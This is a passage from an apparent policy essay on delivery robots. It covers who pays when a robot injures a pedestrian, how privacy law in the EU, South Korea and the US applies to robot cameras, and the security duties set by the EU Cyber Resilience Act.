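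The government's reasons for the change apply almost equally well to delivery robots. It argues that injured people often cannot identify the rider or prove carelessness, and that rental companies should carry the risk because they profit from the scooters. If the companies have to pay for accidents, they will add scooters only where the benefit exceeds the cost. ADAC, Germany's largest motoring club, had long called for the change and describes the exemption for scooters as a liability gap.

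The main objections were about private owners. According to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), the far-right AfD wanted to limit strict liability to commercial rental, and the Greens thought marked parking zones would solve more of the problem. Neither is a strong objection for delivery robots, because companies operate them.

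### The responsibility-gap argument

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can be responsible for what a learning machine does. Andreas Matthias set out the best-known version in a 2004 article, *The responsibility gap*. Applied to an operator, the argument runs:

1. The operator can neither predict nor control what a learning machine will do.
2. People are responsible only for what they can predict or control.
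3. Therefore, when a learning machine causes harm, no one is responsible.

The first premise is plausible for a single movement but not for the overall risk. The contractor cannot know that its robot will encounter this girl on this morning, but it can know that a large fleet passing shop doors at 1.4 m/s will occasionally hit a child, and it controls the routes, the hours and the number of robots. Matthias's argument is stronger for machines that keep learning on the street, because their past record is a weaker guide to what they will do next, although the operator can still stop using them.

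The second premise is reasonable for blame, as long as it includes earlier choices. Drunk drivers may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but they deserve blame for setting off. A company that sends a robot it knows to be erratic into a crowd can deserve blame for that decision. The premise is false as a claim about who has to pay, because employers and the keepers of cars pay for mistakes they could not have predicted.

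The conclusion also goes further than the premises, which cover only the operator. Matthias extends the argument to programmers, who in his view lose control as the machine learns from its surroundings. But somebody still chooses the training data, decides how much testing is enough and sets the speed limit. If several companies each had a little control, it may be hard to divide the blame between them, but that doesn't mean nobody is to blame.

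The argument is right about a smaller group of cases, in which everyone took reasonable care and someone was hurt anyway. Nobody deserves blame for those, just as nobody may deserve it when a careful driver hits a child. The philosopher John Danaher describes a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone but find no suitable person. One suggestion for Chinese law is to deactivate the robot in public or even let the victim strike it. This might comfort some people, but it would not cover the victim's medical bills, and it could damage the evidence.

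Perlo and colleagues ask whom to blame and how to collect damages if an autonomous robotic surgeon removes a healthy organ. These questions need separate answers. Blaming someone fairly requires knowing what they did and could have done, but the law can ensure that the patient is compensated just by specifying who must pay.

### Who would pay the girl

Several existing or proposed rules could apply to a collision like the girl's, in which the robot has no defect. The table assumes that each rule covers the courier, though not all of them do today.

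| Rule | What the girl would receive |
|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | Compensation only if she proves that the contractor was careless |
| EU AI Liability Directive, as proposed | The same, with some help in proving the cause |
| Safe harbor proposed for Chinese law | Probably nothing, if a careful person would also have hit her |
| UK rules for self-driving vehicles | Compensation from the insurer, if the robot "caused" the accident |
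| Strict operator liability | Compensation from the contractor, even if it was careful |
| Compulsory insurance alone | No new claim, but money to pay any claim she has |
| No-fault compensation fund | Benefits at the level the fund sets |

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires every authorized self-driving vehicle to have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company that answers to the regulator for how the vehicle drives. The regulator can fine this company or withdraw the authorization. A vehicle that travels without a responsible person on board also needs a licensed operator. An earlier act, from 2018, makes the insurer pay compensation when a self-driving vehicle causes an accident, then lets the insurer recover the money from whoever was at fault.

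This is a good way to separate sanctions from compensation. Naming one company as responsible for the courier would stop the contractor, the manufacturer and the AI supplier from each referring the regulator to the others. But it would not settle the girl's claim, because the insurer could argue that she caused the accident by running out. Parliament wrote these rules for road vehicles, so a two-legged robot on the sidewalk would probably need its own.

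In October 2020, the European Parliament called for strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI, with compensation for death or injury capped at €2 million. It distinguished the "frontend operator", who runs the system and benefits from it, from the "backend operator", who supplies data and continuing technical support. The contractor would be the frontend operator, and the AI supplier would probably be the backend operator.

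The Commission chose a weaker approach in the AI Liability Directive it proposed in 2022. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI. Under certain conditions, they would also have presumed that a defendant's carelessness caused the AI's harmful behavior, but the injured person would normally still have had to show the carelessness. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive might have helped the man at the scaffolding, but it would have done little for the girl, because perhaps nobody was careless in her case.

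China already has a partial no-fault rule for road traffic. When a motor vehicle hits a pedestrian and the driver was not at fault, the driver's side still bears up to 10% of the loss. Legal scholars have proposed a different rule for humanoids, which would make the manufacturer mainly liable because it can prevent accidents most cheaply. Each robot would have a black box to record human commands and the software's actions. But the manufacturer would not be liable if the robot had behaved at least as well as a reasonable person.

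The black box is an excellent idea because it would show who was steering. The focus on manufacturers makes sense for household humanoids, whose owners can do little about the design, but less sense for the contractor, which can reroute its robots at short notice. The "reasonable person" test would leave the girl without compensation if a human courier moving at the same pace would also have hit her.

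Compensation funds depend on the liability rules behind them. Germany's fund for road victims can pay when a vehicle is uninsured or nobody can identify it, but before the scooter reform, a person hit by an unidentified scooter had to prove that its rider was careless. New Zealand's public accident scheme goes further. It pays for treatment and part of lost earnings regardless of fault, and in return people generally cannot sue for their injuries. A similar fund for robots, with a levy on each machine, would help the girl, but if the levy were flat, careful and careless operators would pay the same amount.

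The best of these rules for commercial robots seems to be strict liability for the operator, with compulsory insurance and a direct claim against the insurer. The girl would know whom to claim from and wouldn't need to understand the software. The contractor would have a reason to choose quieter routes, and its insurer could try to recover the money from the manufacturer if the robot was defective.

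A fair objection to strict liability for robots is that a human courier who walked into the same girl despite taking care would owe her nothing, and in many countries neither would a careful cyclist. A 60 kg robot at walking pace is much closer to either of them than to a car. The case for strict liability therefore depends less on exceptional danger than on who can find the evidence and spread the cost. A company with a thousand robots can do both far more easily than a child's parents. An ordinary negligence rule may be enough for a light household robot that follows its owner to the shops.

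Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages reports that insurers' claims against manufacturers over automated vehicles are often slow and unsuccessful because software errors are hard to prove and access to the data is limited. If the same happened with robots, operators would pay for manufacturers' mistakes through their premiums. Giving insurers a right to see the robot's records would reduce the problem.

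### What insurers cover

Electric scooters give an idea of what strict liability might cost. German insurers covered 990,000 of them in 2023 and settled about 5,000 third-party claims, roughly one for every 200 scooters. Private owners pay €25–35 a year for insurance. According to estimates in the Bundestag bill, strict liability will increase the number of settled claims by about 20% and add a few euros to the annual premium. The governing CDU/CSU group said insurers had ruled out any premium changes. Even if a delivery robot caused ten times as many claims as a scooter, the extra cost would probably be tens of euros a year.

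That comparison is rough, because a robot works all day and its claims may be more expensive. Insurers also have years of data on scooters but little on robots, and an insurer that cannot estimate the risk may charge too much or refuse to cover it.

Some insurers have begun to exclude AI from coverage. Verisk, whose standard policy wording many US insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The exclusions are aimed at systems that learn from data and produce content or responses. A chatbot clearly qualifies, but it is debatable whether a robot's vision-language-action model does, since its output is movement. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large insurers, including AIG and W. R. Berkley, had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies with AI exclusions.

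In 2025, the start-up Armilla launched a policy through the Lloyd's of London market that covers losses when an AI system performs worse than expected. Chinese insurers, including Ping An, introduced policies for humanoids and similar robots. These policies can cover injuries to third parties as well as damage to the robot.

Serve Robotics (2026) warns investors in a quarterly report that mistakes in human supervision, lost connections and faulty software could injure people and lead to uninsured losses. A city that asks only for an insurance certificate might miss an exclusion for these causes. The city should require the policy to cover injuries whether software or a remote operator was in control, and to let the injured person claim directly from the insurer.

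## Cameras, microphones and network links: personal data and security

Without a fence, a robot needs to collect far more data about people. According to *Data protection and Physical AI*, an article by the law firm CMS, a laser scanner that guards a factory robot essentially sends a single bit, "protective field violated", and no image of the person who crossed the line. On a sidewalk, the robot needs detailed images of everyone nearby. The cameras a delivery robot uses to avoid pedestrians also capture their faces, who they are with and when they passed.

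### What a robot records and who receives it

The courier has several kinds of sensor, and most of them pick up something about bystanders.

| Data | Why the robot needs it | What it can reveal about a bystander |
|---|---|---|
| Video | To detect people and read traffic signals | Face, clothing, companions |
| Depth images and laser scans | To measure distances | Body shape and gait |
| Sound | To take spoken commands and hear sirens | Conversations |
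| Location and time | To navigate | Where a person in the video was, and when |
| Radio signals | To connect and to estimate its position | Identifiers of nearby phones and home networks |
| Forces on the joints | To notice contact | That someone touched the robot, and how hard |

A manufacturer can't avoid data protection law just by leaving out the color camera. CMS points out that laser scans contain body outlines and gait patterns, which can often identify a person when combined with the time and place.

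Personal data in radio signals is easy to overlook. In 2010, Google admitted that its Street View cars, which photograph streets for its maps, had also recorded fragments of private messages from open Wi-Fi networks. A delivery robot that logs nearby networks to work out its position could also collect phone and router identifiers.

The robot's own computer can do most of the processing. Some camera chips can even classify objects and estimate postures themselves, so the main computer could receive only the message that a person is two meters away. But images still leave the robot. Its remote operators need live video when it gets stuck, the manufacturer wants recordings of faults, and the AI supplier wants training examples. The police may ask for footage of a crime. Engineers often log everything the sensors produce. CMS calls these logs indispensable for finding faults, but they also record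 in detail the place where the robot worked.

### How a moving fleet differs from a fixed camera

A fixed camera films one place, and people who live nearby can learn where it is, but a delivery robot films as it travels. If it passes 100 people an hour, it films about 1,000 people in a ten-hour day, and a fleet of 1,000 robots films about a million people a day.

Many of those million sightings are of the same people. A commuter who meets one robot each morning and another each evening appears in ten time-stamped recordings a week. Together, the recordings could show roughly where she lives, when she leaves home and who walks with her. A company would need a fixed camera on every street to learn as much. But a person or a program must first recognize her as the same woman in each recording.

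European guidance on video surveillance relies heavily on property boundaries. In its summary *Video devices & data protection* (2026), the European Data Protection Board, in which the EU's national regulators cooperate, gives the example of a bookshop that wants to prevent vandalism. The shop's cameras should generally film only its own premises. That limit doesn't work for the courier robot, which operates mainly on other people's premises and on public ground.

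The closest equivalent to a robot's camera may be a camera in a car. When a member of the European Parliament asked about car cameras, the chair of the European Data Protection Board replied that differing national rules make full consistency harder to achieve. The reply, *Response to your Inquiry Regarding the Data Protection Assessment* (Talus, 2025), lists separate guidance from Austria, Ireland, Luxembourg, Germany and France. A contractor that sends robots into all five countries would have to read each country's guidance.

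### Who is responsible for the courier's data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person. Video of a stranger counts as personal data even if the contractor doesn't know her name, because somebody could recognize her. It also counts if the robot discards each image after a fraction of a second, although this intrudes on her much less than storing the video would.

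The GDPR doesn't apply to individuals acting for purely personal or household reasons. The owner of a household humanoid can usually rely on this exemption, at least indoors, but the contractor can't because it is a business. The EDPB interprets the exemption narrowly, and a home camera that constantly records the street falls outside it. So would, probably, a humanoid that films passers-by from its owner's front garden all day. According to CMS, the exemption never covers a manufacturer that processes the recordings in its own cloud.

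The contractor is normally the controller of the data the courier collects, because it decides why and how to process the data. A manufacturer that stores recordings only on the contractor's behalf is a processor and must follow the contractor's instructions. The manufacturer becomes a controller if it uses the recordings for its own purposes, such as improving its next model. The same applies to the AI supplier.

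Two companies that decide together why and how to process personal data are joint controllers. The retailer could become one if it asked the contractor to count how many people look into its shop window. This might be true even if it received only the totals, since the EU's highest court ruled in 2018 that a joint controller doesn't need access to the personal data. People may assert their rights against either joint controller, which helps a pedestrian who has seen only the retailer's logo on the robot.

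The remote operators work outside the European Economic Area. If an outside call center employs them, letting them see through the robot's cameras counts as a transfer of data abroad and needs legal safeguards, such as standard contract clauses approved by the European Commission. In May 2025, Ireland's data protection regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mainly because staff in China had remote access to European users' data and the company had not shown that the data was adequately protected there.

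The shop's staff need separate attention because they meet the courier robot every day, and its logs show when they take breaks and how fast they load parcels. In Germany, an employer generally needs the works council's agreement before introducing equipment that can monitor staff, even if the employer doesn't intend to use it that way.

### A legal basis for filming strangers

Every use of personal data needs a legal basis. Consent is unrealistic on a sidewalk, because the contractor would need it from everyone in view. Machinery law requires a robot in an open area to detect people, but CMS thinks this generally doesn't provide a legal basis, because safety rules require a company to manage the risk but let it choose how.

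That leaves legitimate interest, which the EDPB divides into three questions:

1. Does the company, or someone else, have a legitimate interest?
2. Is the processing really necessary for it?
3. Do the interests or rights of the people affected override it?

Delivering parcels without hurting anyone is a legitimate interest. Cameras are necessary for this because a laser scanner alone isn't enough on a sidewalk, but storing footage of the whole trip isn't necessary. Whether the interests of the people filmed outweigh the operator's depends on the robot's design and route. The GDPR gives particular weight to children's interests, so a route past a school gate is harder to justify than one through a business park.

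German case law on dashboard cameras suggests how much a robot may record in public. In 2018, the Federal Court of Justice found that continuous recording without an incident broke data protection law, but that short recordings triggered by an incident might be lawful. CMS concludes that a robot may use its cameras to navigate but may not store all the footage.

This basis doesn't automatically cover training, so if the AI supplier wants to train its next model on the courier's video, it needs its own legal basis. The EDPB accepted in 2024 that legitimate interest can cover AI training, subject to the same three questions and strong safeguards. If someone could extract personal data from the finished model, the GDPR would apply to the model too.

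Before the first trip, the contractor will normally also have to write a data protection impact assessment, which the GDPR requires for large-scale, systematic monitoring of public areas. CMS sensibly suggests preparing it together with the robot's safety assessment. The number of cameras, their resolution and how long they store images affect both.

### Notice after the Stockholm ruling

A recent EU case resembles the courier's. Ticket inspectors in Stockholm wore body cameras that recorded images and sound throughout their shifts (Pingen, *ECJ Clarifies GDPR Information Duties for Body Cameras in Public Transport*, 2026). The cameras overwrote each recording after one minute unless somebody saved it (A&O Shearman, *CJEU delivers preliminary ruling on obligation to provide information*, 2026). Sweden's regulator fined the transport company, partly for telling passengers too little. The company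 argued that it had collected the data indirectly, which would have changed what it had to tell passengers and when.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected this argument on 18 December 2025. According to its press release, *GDPR* (2025), observing people counts as collecting data directly from them, even if they do nothing and don't know about it. The company therefore had to give certain information immediately. The operative part of the judgment, in *Case C-422/24, Storstockholms Lokaltrafik* (2026), confirms that Article 13 of the GDPR governs such cases, not Article 14. The Court left the decision on the fine to the Swedish court.

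The choice of article matters for robots because Article 14 gives a company up to a month to inform people and excuses it if informing them would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. Article 13 allows neither the delay nor the exemption. The Court did not consider robots, but a courier robot's camera observes people just as directly as an inspector's does. The contractor therefore can't argue that there are too many people on the sidewalk to inform.

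The Court allows the company to give the information in layers, with the most important points on a sign and the rest in an easily accessible place. The EDPB wants the sign to be at eye level and visible before people enter the monitored area. The sign should state the purpose, the controller, people's rights and where to find the details.

The area a walking robot monitors moves with it, so its camera can film a pedestrian before she can read the notice on its chest. Suppose the camera can capture a recognizable face from 15 m, she can read the notice from 4 m, and she and the robot approach each other at a combined 3 m/s. The camera films her for nearly four seconds before she can read the notice, and she then has 1.3 seconds until they meet.

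The contractor can improve on this by putting signs at the shop door and in the lobby and publishing a map of its routes. The robot could carry a large camera symbol, the contractor's name and a QR code. A short spoken notice would help blind pedestrians, whom the other measures don't help. The robot would still film some people before they knew about it, and no court has yet decided whether these measures are enough for a robot.

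### When a passer-by objects

People may object to processing based on legitimate interest for reasons related to their particular situation. The company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. Under European guidance on video, a company without such grounds may monitor identifiable people only if it can stop the camera immediately on request, or if the area is closed to the public and everyone approves before entering. Sidewalks are open to the public, so the company would have to be able to stop the cameras on request, but a robot that switched off its cameras might collide with the person who objected.

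Suppose a woman hiding from a violent former partner asks the courier robot not to film her. The contractor has a compelling reason to detect her, but not to keep the video or send it to the AI supplier. Her objection should therefore stop storage and reuse but not detection. If the robot had a button that erased the last few minutes of video, the contractor could honor her objection without asking for her name. The button should not erase recordings of a collision or a theft.

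She may also ask for a copy of any footage of herself, though the company may have to blur other people in it. She has to help the company find the footage. For a shopping mall with 30,000 visitors a day, the guidance suggests that visitors say when they passed, to within about an hour. On a street, she would also need to say where.

If the contractor ignores her, the data protection authority can fine it up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. She can also claim compensation, including for distress, but she has to show that the breach caused her actual harm.

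### Recognizing faces

A robot usually performs biometric identification when it works out who somebody is, but generally not when it only detects that somebody is in the way. For biometric identification, the GDPR requires a stronger justification, often explicit consent. The EDPB gives the example of a hotel whose cameras recognize VIP guests. The VIPs have agreed, but the hotel also needs consent from every other guest whose face the system scans.

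A courier robot that recognized its customer by face in the lobby would have the same problem, because it would also scan the neighbors. A code on the customer's phone identifies the customer without scanning anyone.

The EU's AI Act has banned some biometric uses outright since February 2025:

- Nobody may build or expand a facial recognition database by indiscriminately scraping faces from the internet or from CCTV footage. It is unclear whether a robot's recordings count as CCTV footage.
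- Employers and schools may not use AI to infer emotions from people's faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. The retailer couldn't use the courier to check whether its staff look bored. This ban does not cover the mood of customers.
- Nobody may sort people by their biometric data to infer their race, political opinions, union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation.
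- The police may not identify people remotely and in real time in public spaces, apart from narrow exceptions such as finding a missing person or preventing an imminent terrorist attack. A police robot that compared every passing face with a list of petty thieves would break this rule.

The ban on real-time identification applies only to law enforcement. A shop's security robot that looked for known shoplifters would not normally break it, but the shop would still have to comply with the GDPR and could rarely rely on the shoplifters' consent to do so.

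### South Korea's rule for moving cameras

Article 25-2 of South Korea's *Personal Information Protection Act* (2023), written specifically for moving cameras, restricts filming people in public places for work. The *Enforcement Decree of the Personal Information Protection Act* extends this to cameras mounted on movable objects such as vehicles and drones, and Yulchon's *PIPC Publishes New Guideline on the Protection and Use* (2024) lists robots among the devices covered.

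A company may film if it has one of the act's ordinary legal grounds, such as consent. It may also film if it makes the filming clear and the person doesn't refuse, as long as the filming stays within reasonable limits and is unlikely to infringe unduly on the person's rights. Either way, it must announce the filming, for example by light, sound or a signboard. Filming in places such as toilets, saunas and changing rooms is forbidden, except for rescue and first aid.

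This gives robot companies clearer instructions than the GDPR does. But it treats not objecting as permission, even for pedestrians who never noticed the light and so made no real choice.

South Korea's regulator published a guide in October 2024. Companies that film with delivery robots to develop self-driving AI must disclose the filming and its details, according to Asia Business Daily's *To Use Videos Filmed by Autonomous Vehicles and Robots for AI*. Werner (2024), in *South Korea Sets New Standards for AI Development*, reports that they must also disguise faces and license plates before training AI on the footage, unless they meet strict conditions for using the original footage.

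Companies found this too restrictive. Asia Business Daily's *How Will Personal Data Be Collected and Protected in Physical AI?* reports that Hyundai staff told the regulator in May 2026 that getting consent in advance was difficult and that a shortage of original footage made training inefficient. Developers argue that disguising footage can destroy details of pedestrians' posture and small movements that an AI system has to learn from. In June, makers of self-driving cars got a legal basis for using original video, according to Edaily's *자율주행차 원본 영상 활용 허용…AI 개발 족쇄 풀려* (2026).

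In August, parliament passed a broader exception for AI development. Its main conditions are that pseudonymized or anonymized data would be inadequate for the purpose, the project serves a public or social need, and the regulator approves it, normally within 30 days (방, 2026, *"AI용 데이터 쉽게 활용"...특례 신설 개보위법 개정안 국회 통과*). Robot developers previously had to rely on temporary exemptions that lasted four years at most.

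The exception takes effect on 9 March 2027. According to 장 (2026), in *[AI는 지금] AI 개인정보 특례 내년 3월 시행…기업들, 데이터 관리체계 손질해야*, the risk to privacy must also be markedly low, and companies will need to show a benefit to society, not just convenience or faster development. A delivery company might struggle to qualify if it only wanted cheaper deliveries, but would have a good case if it wanted its robots to recognize wheelchair users earlier.

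The Korean approach has an advantage over the European one because the regulator decides first and will publish information on how companies use the exception. Under the European approach, the AI supplier weighs its own interest against the public's, and an authority may never check the result. However, neither system gives the people in the footage a say before training starts.

### The American patchwork

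The United States has no general federal privacy law, so the rules for the courier depend on the state.

Illinois has the strictest biometric law. Since 2008, a company there has needed a written release before it scans the geometry of someone's face. People can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it acted intentionally or recklessly. Delivery robots already work in Chicago, and a company whose robot scanned 1,000 different people a day without a release could face $1 million a day in negligence claims. The law doesn't cover ordinary photographs, so it probably doesn't apply to a robot that only detects people. Texas and Washington State also have biometric laws, but there the attorney general enforces them.

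About twenty US states have general privacy laws, which typically let residents see and delete their data and refuse its sale. These laws help bystanders less than the GDPR does, mainly because a company usually needs no particular legal basis to film a public street. Most also apply only to companies above a certain size, they exempt publicly available information, and individuals can rarely sue.

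Microphones can cause more legal trouble than cameras. Federal law lets a person record a conversation if one participant agrees, but some states, including California, Florida and Pennsylvania, generally require everyone's agreement if the conversation is private. Two neighbors talking quietly in the lobby may well expect privacy. The courier robot could listen for its wake word on its own chip and save no sound until it detects that word.

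### Footage for the police and for training

In 2023, two people tried to steal a Serve robot in Los Angeles. The robot's video helped convict them, according to Engadget's *A food delivery robot's footage led to a criminal conviction in LA*. Emails obtained by 404 Media show that the company sent video to the police without being asked, months before it answered a subpoena. It had met with the police beforehand to "open a line of communication". According to Quintana (2023), in *Serve Robotics Gave Footage to LAPD After Attempted "Bot-Napping"*, the Los Angeles police said they get footage only when the robot company is the victim of a crime.

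Crime victims commonly give the police evidence, as a shop owner would. The harder case is footage of a crime that a robot merely walks past. The police statement describes past practice and doesn't bind anyone in the future. American police may ask for such footage, and the company may hand it over voluntarily. A fleet's recordings might get more protection if the police used them to follow one person for weeks, because the Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that the police generally need a warrant for long-term phone location records.

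In the EU, handing footage to the police needs its own legal basis. A national law that obliges the contractor to help an investigation is enough. If the contractor volunteers a recording, it should at least have a reasonable suspicion that a crime took place. A standing arrangement to send the police everything would be very hard to justify.

In the best-known leak of robot training data, contract workers posted images on social media that test versions of iRobot's Roomba vacuum cleaner had taken in people's homes, including one of a woman on the toilet. MIT Technology Review reported in 2022 that the workers had been labeling the images to train AI. iRobot said that the testers had agreed to share their data, though they probably didn't expect the images to end up on social media. Pedestrians filmed by a delivery robot have signed no such agreement to share their data.

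Outdoor footage is valuable too. Coco, whose delivery robots work in several American cities, announced a partnership with OpenAI in 2025 that reportedly gives OpenAI access to data from the robots. A city that wants to know where such recordings go should make disclosure a permit condition, because few pedestrians will find out on their own.

### Whether lights, blurring and on-device processing help

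A recording light is useful only if people notice it. In *Somebody's Watching Me?* (2015), Portnoff and colleagues tested the small lights on laptop webcams. Fewer than half of the participants noticed the light while working on the computer, and only about one in twenty noticed it while doing something else nearby. A robot attracts more attention than a webcam, but people may look at its legs rather than the light.

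People also have to understand what the light means. A green light on a robot could mean that it is recording, that its battery is full or that it is safe to pass. *In Situ with Bystanders of Augmented Reality Glasses* (Denning et al., 2014) reports interviews with 31 people in cafés near someone wearing a mock-up of camera glasses. Many were indifferent, but others wanted to be asked for permission or to be able to block the recording, and a light provides neither option. A city could test a robot's light cheaply by asking 50 people whether the robot that just passed was filming them.

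Blurring protects people who don't notice the robot, but only if the software finds their faces. If it finds 99% of them, a robot that films 1,000 people a day stores ten unblurred faces each day, and a fleet of 1,000 such robots stores 10,000. Software can also identify people through light blurring. *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning* (McPherson et al., 2016) showed that neural networks can be trained to identify people in blurred and pixelated images. Covering the face with a solid block works better, although clothing, gait and a regular route may still identify someone. The blurred copy isn't anonymous if the contractor keeps the original.

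A study of ImageNet, a large image collection, found that blurring faces reduced the accuracy of object recognition by no more than about one percentage point, which is some evidence against companies' objection that blurring spoils training data. Blurring may do more harm when a robot has to predict whether a pedestrian has seen it, because that is harder than recognizing objects and the pedestrian's eyes matter. The AI supplier could reasonably use blurred video for most training and ask volunteers to be filmed unblurred for the rest.

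Processing on the device protects people best, because images that the robot never stores or sends can't leak from a server. However, the robot has to send video when a remote operator helps it. If the courier needs two minutes of help every hour, its operators see live video for a thirtieth of the day and see about 33 of the 1,000 people. The contractor can forbid operators to record the video and can blur faces in it, since they need to see where people are but don't need to identify them.

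### Deleting footage and proving fault

Deleting video quickly protects passers-by's privacy, but it can destroy evidence that an injured person needs. The EDPB says that keeping video for a few days is often enough for ordinary surveillance, because owners usually discover damage within a day or two. If a company automatically deletes video after two days, a person who asks for it on the third day will not get it. The child injured by the courier has three years to sue, but her family may not think of the video in the first week.

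The amount of stored data depends on how long the robots keep video. A fleet of 1,000 robots holds video of about 1,700 people at any moment if it deletes footage after one minute, as in Stockholm, and about three million sightings if it deletes footage after three days.

A good compromise is for the robot to record in a short loop and automatically save the minute before and after a collision, a fall, hard braking or a remote operator's intervention. It could still lose footage of an accident it doesn't notice. In Tallinn, the delivery robot touched none of the injured bus passengers, so a contact sensor would not have made it save the footage.

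The contractor should therefore keep records without images for longer than video. The robot's speed, its braking, its operators' commands and the positions of the objects it detected take up little space and reveal much less about passers-by. These records could help settle disputes like the Arizona lawsuit, but the family would still need the video to show a child whom the detector missed.

Keeping a robot's encrypted recordings for three days before overwriting them seems justified on crowded routes, provided that nobody may open them without a reported incident and the robot displays a phone number for reporting one. Navigation doesn't require this storage, so the contractor would have to justify it as a way to preserve evidence. The GDPR supports that argument because it lets people ask a company to keep data it would otherwise delete if they need it for a legal claim.

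Machinery law requires a one-year record of safety decisions, but this doesn't settle the question of keeping video, because the record is for the authorities and need not contain any. A court may still admit recordings that a company has kept unlawfully. In the German dashboard camera case, the judges admitted a driver's video as evidence even though making it had broken data protection law.

### Security flaws in robots on sale

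Anyone who breaks into a robot may be able to watch through its cameras and move its body. Researchers have found serious weaknesses in robots from Unitree, the Chinese company whose H1 nearly hit a spectator in Taishan. In early 2025, they reported that the company's Go1 robot dog came with an undocumented remote access service that let outsiders reach the robot over the internet.

That September, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published a flaw in the wireless setup of several newer models, including the G1 and H1 humanoids. The flaw let someone nearby take complete control of a robot, which could then infect others within radio range. Researchers at Alias Robotics, a Spanish security company, separately found that a G1 sent data about its sensors and condition to outside servers every five minutes without notifying its owner. Unitree said at the end of the month that it had fixed most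 of the problems.

These findings come from laboratories, not from attacks on the street. Unitree's robots are an obvious choice for researchers because they are popular, so other brands may be no safer. But a flaw that spreads from robot to robot is especially worrying for a contractor that charges its whole fleet in one room. If an attacker copied the fleet's video, the contractor would normally have to tell the data protection authority within 72 hours. It would also have to inform the people affected if the risk to them was high. Because it has no addresses for passers-by, it would have to inform them through a public announcement.

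### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 sets security rules for products that connect to a network, including the courier robot. The manufacturer must sell the robot without known exploitable flaws and with secure default settings. It must also keep a list of the robot's software components, accept reports of flaws from outside researchers, and provide security updates for as long as the robot is expected to be in use, normally at least five years. Delivery robots aren't on the act's list of products that need stricter checks, so the manufacturer may generally assess the robot's security itself.

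The duties start at different times:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | The manufacturer must report flaws that attackers are exploiting, and severe security incidents. A first warning is due within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. |
| 11 December 2027 | All the other duties apply to products that go on the market from then on. |

The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty also covers robots sold before December 2027, but its design rules apply to them only if someone substantially modifies them after that date. A delivery robot sold in spring 2027 would therefore have to meet the new Machinery Regulation but not the act's design rules. EU radio equipment rules narrow this gap. Since August 2025, they have required internet-connected devices to protect networks and personal data. A security flaw could also make the robot defective under product liability law.

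The United States has no equivalent federal law. California has required "reasonable" security features in connected devices since 2020, but leaves companies and courts to work out what that means for a robot.

The end of the support period may be a practical problem. The manufacturer must tell buyers when it will stop providing security updates, but the act doesn't require the contractor to retire the robot on that date. A city could add that requirement to its permit, so that a 60 kg robot with a camera and a network link doesn't stay on the sidewalk without security updates.
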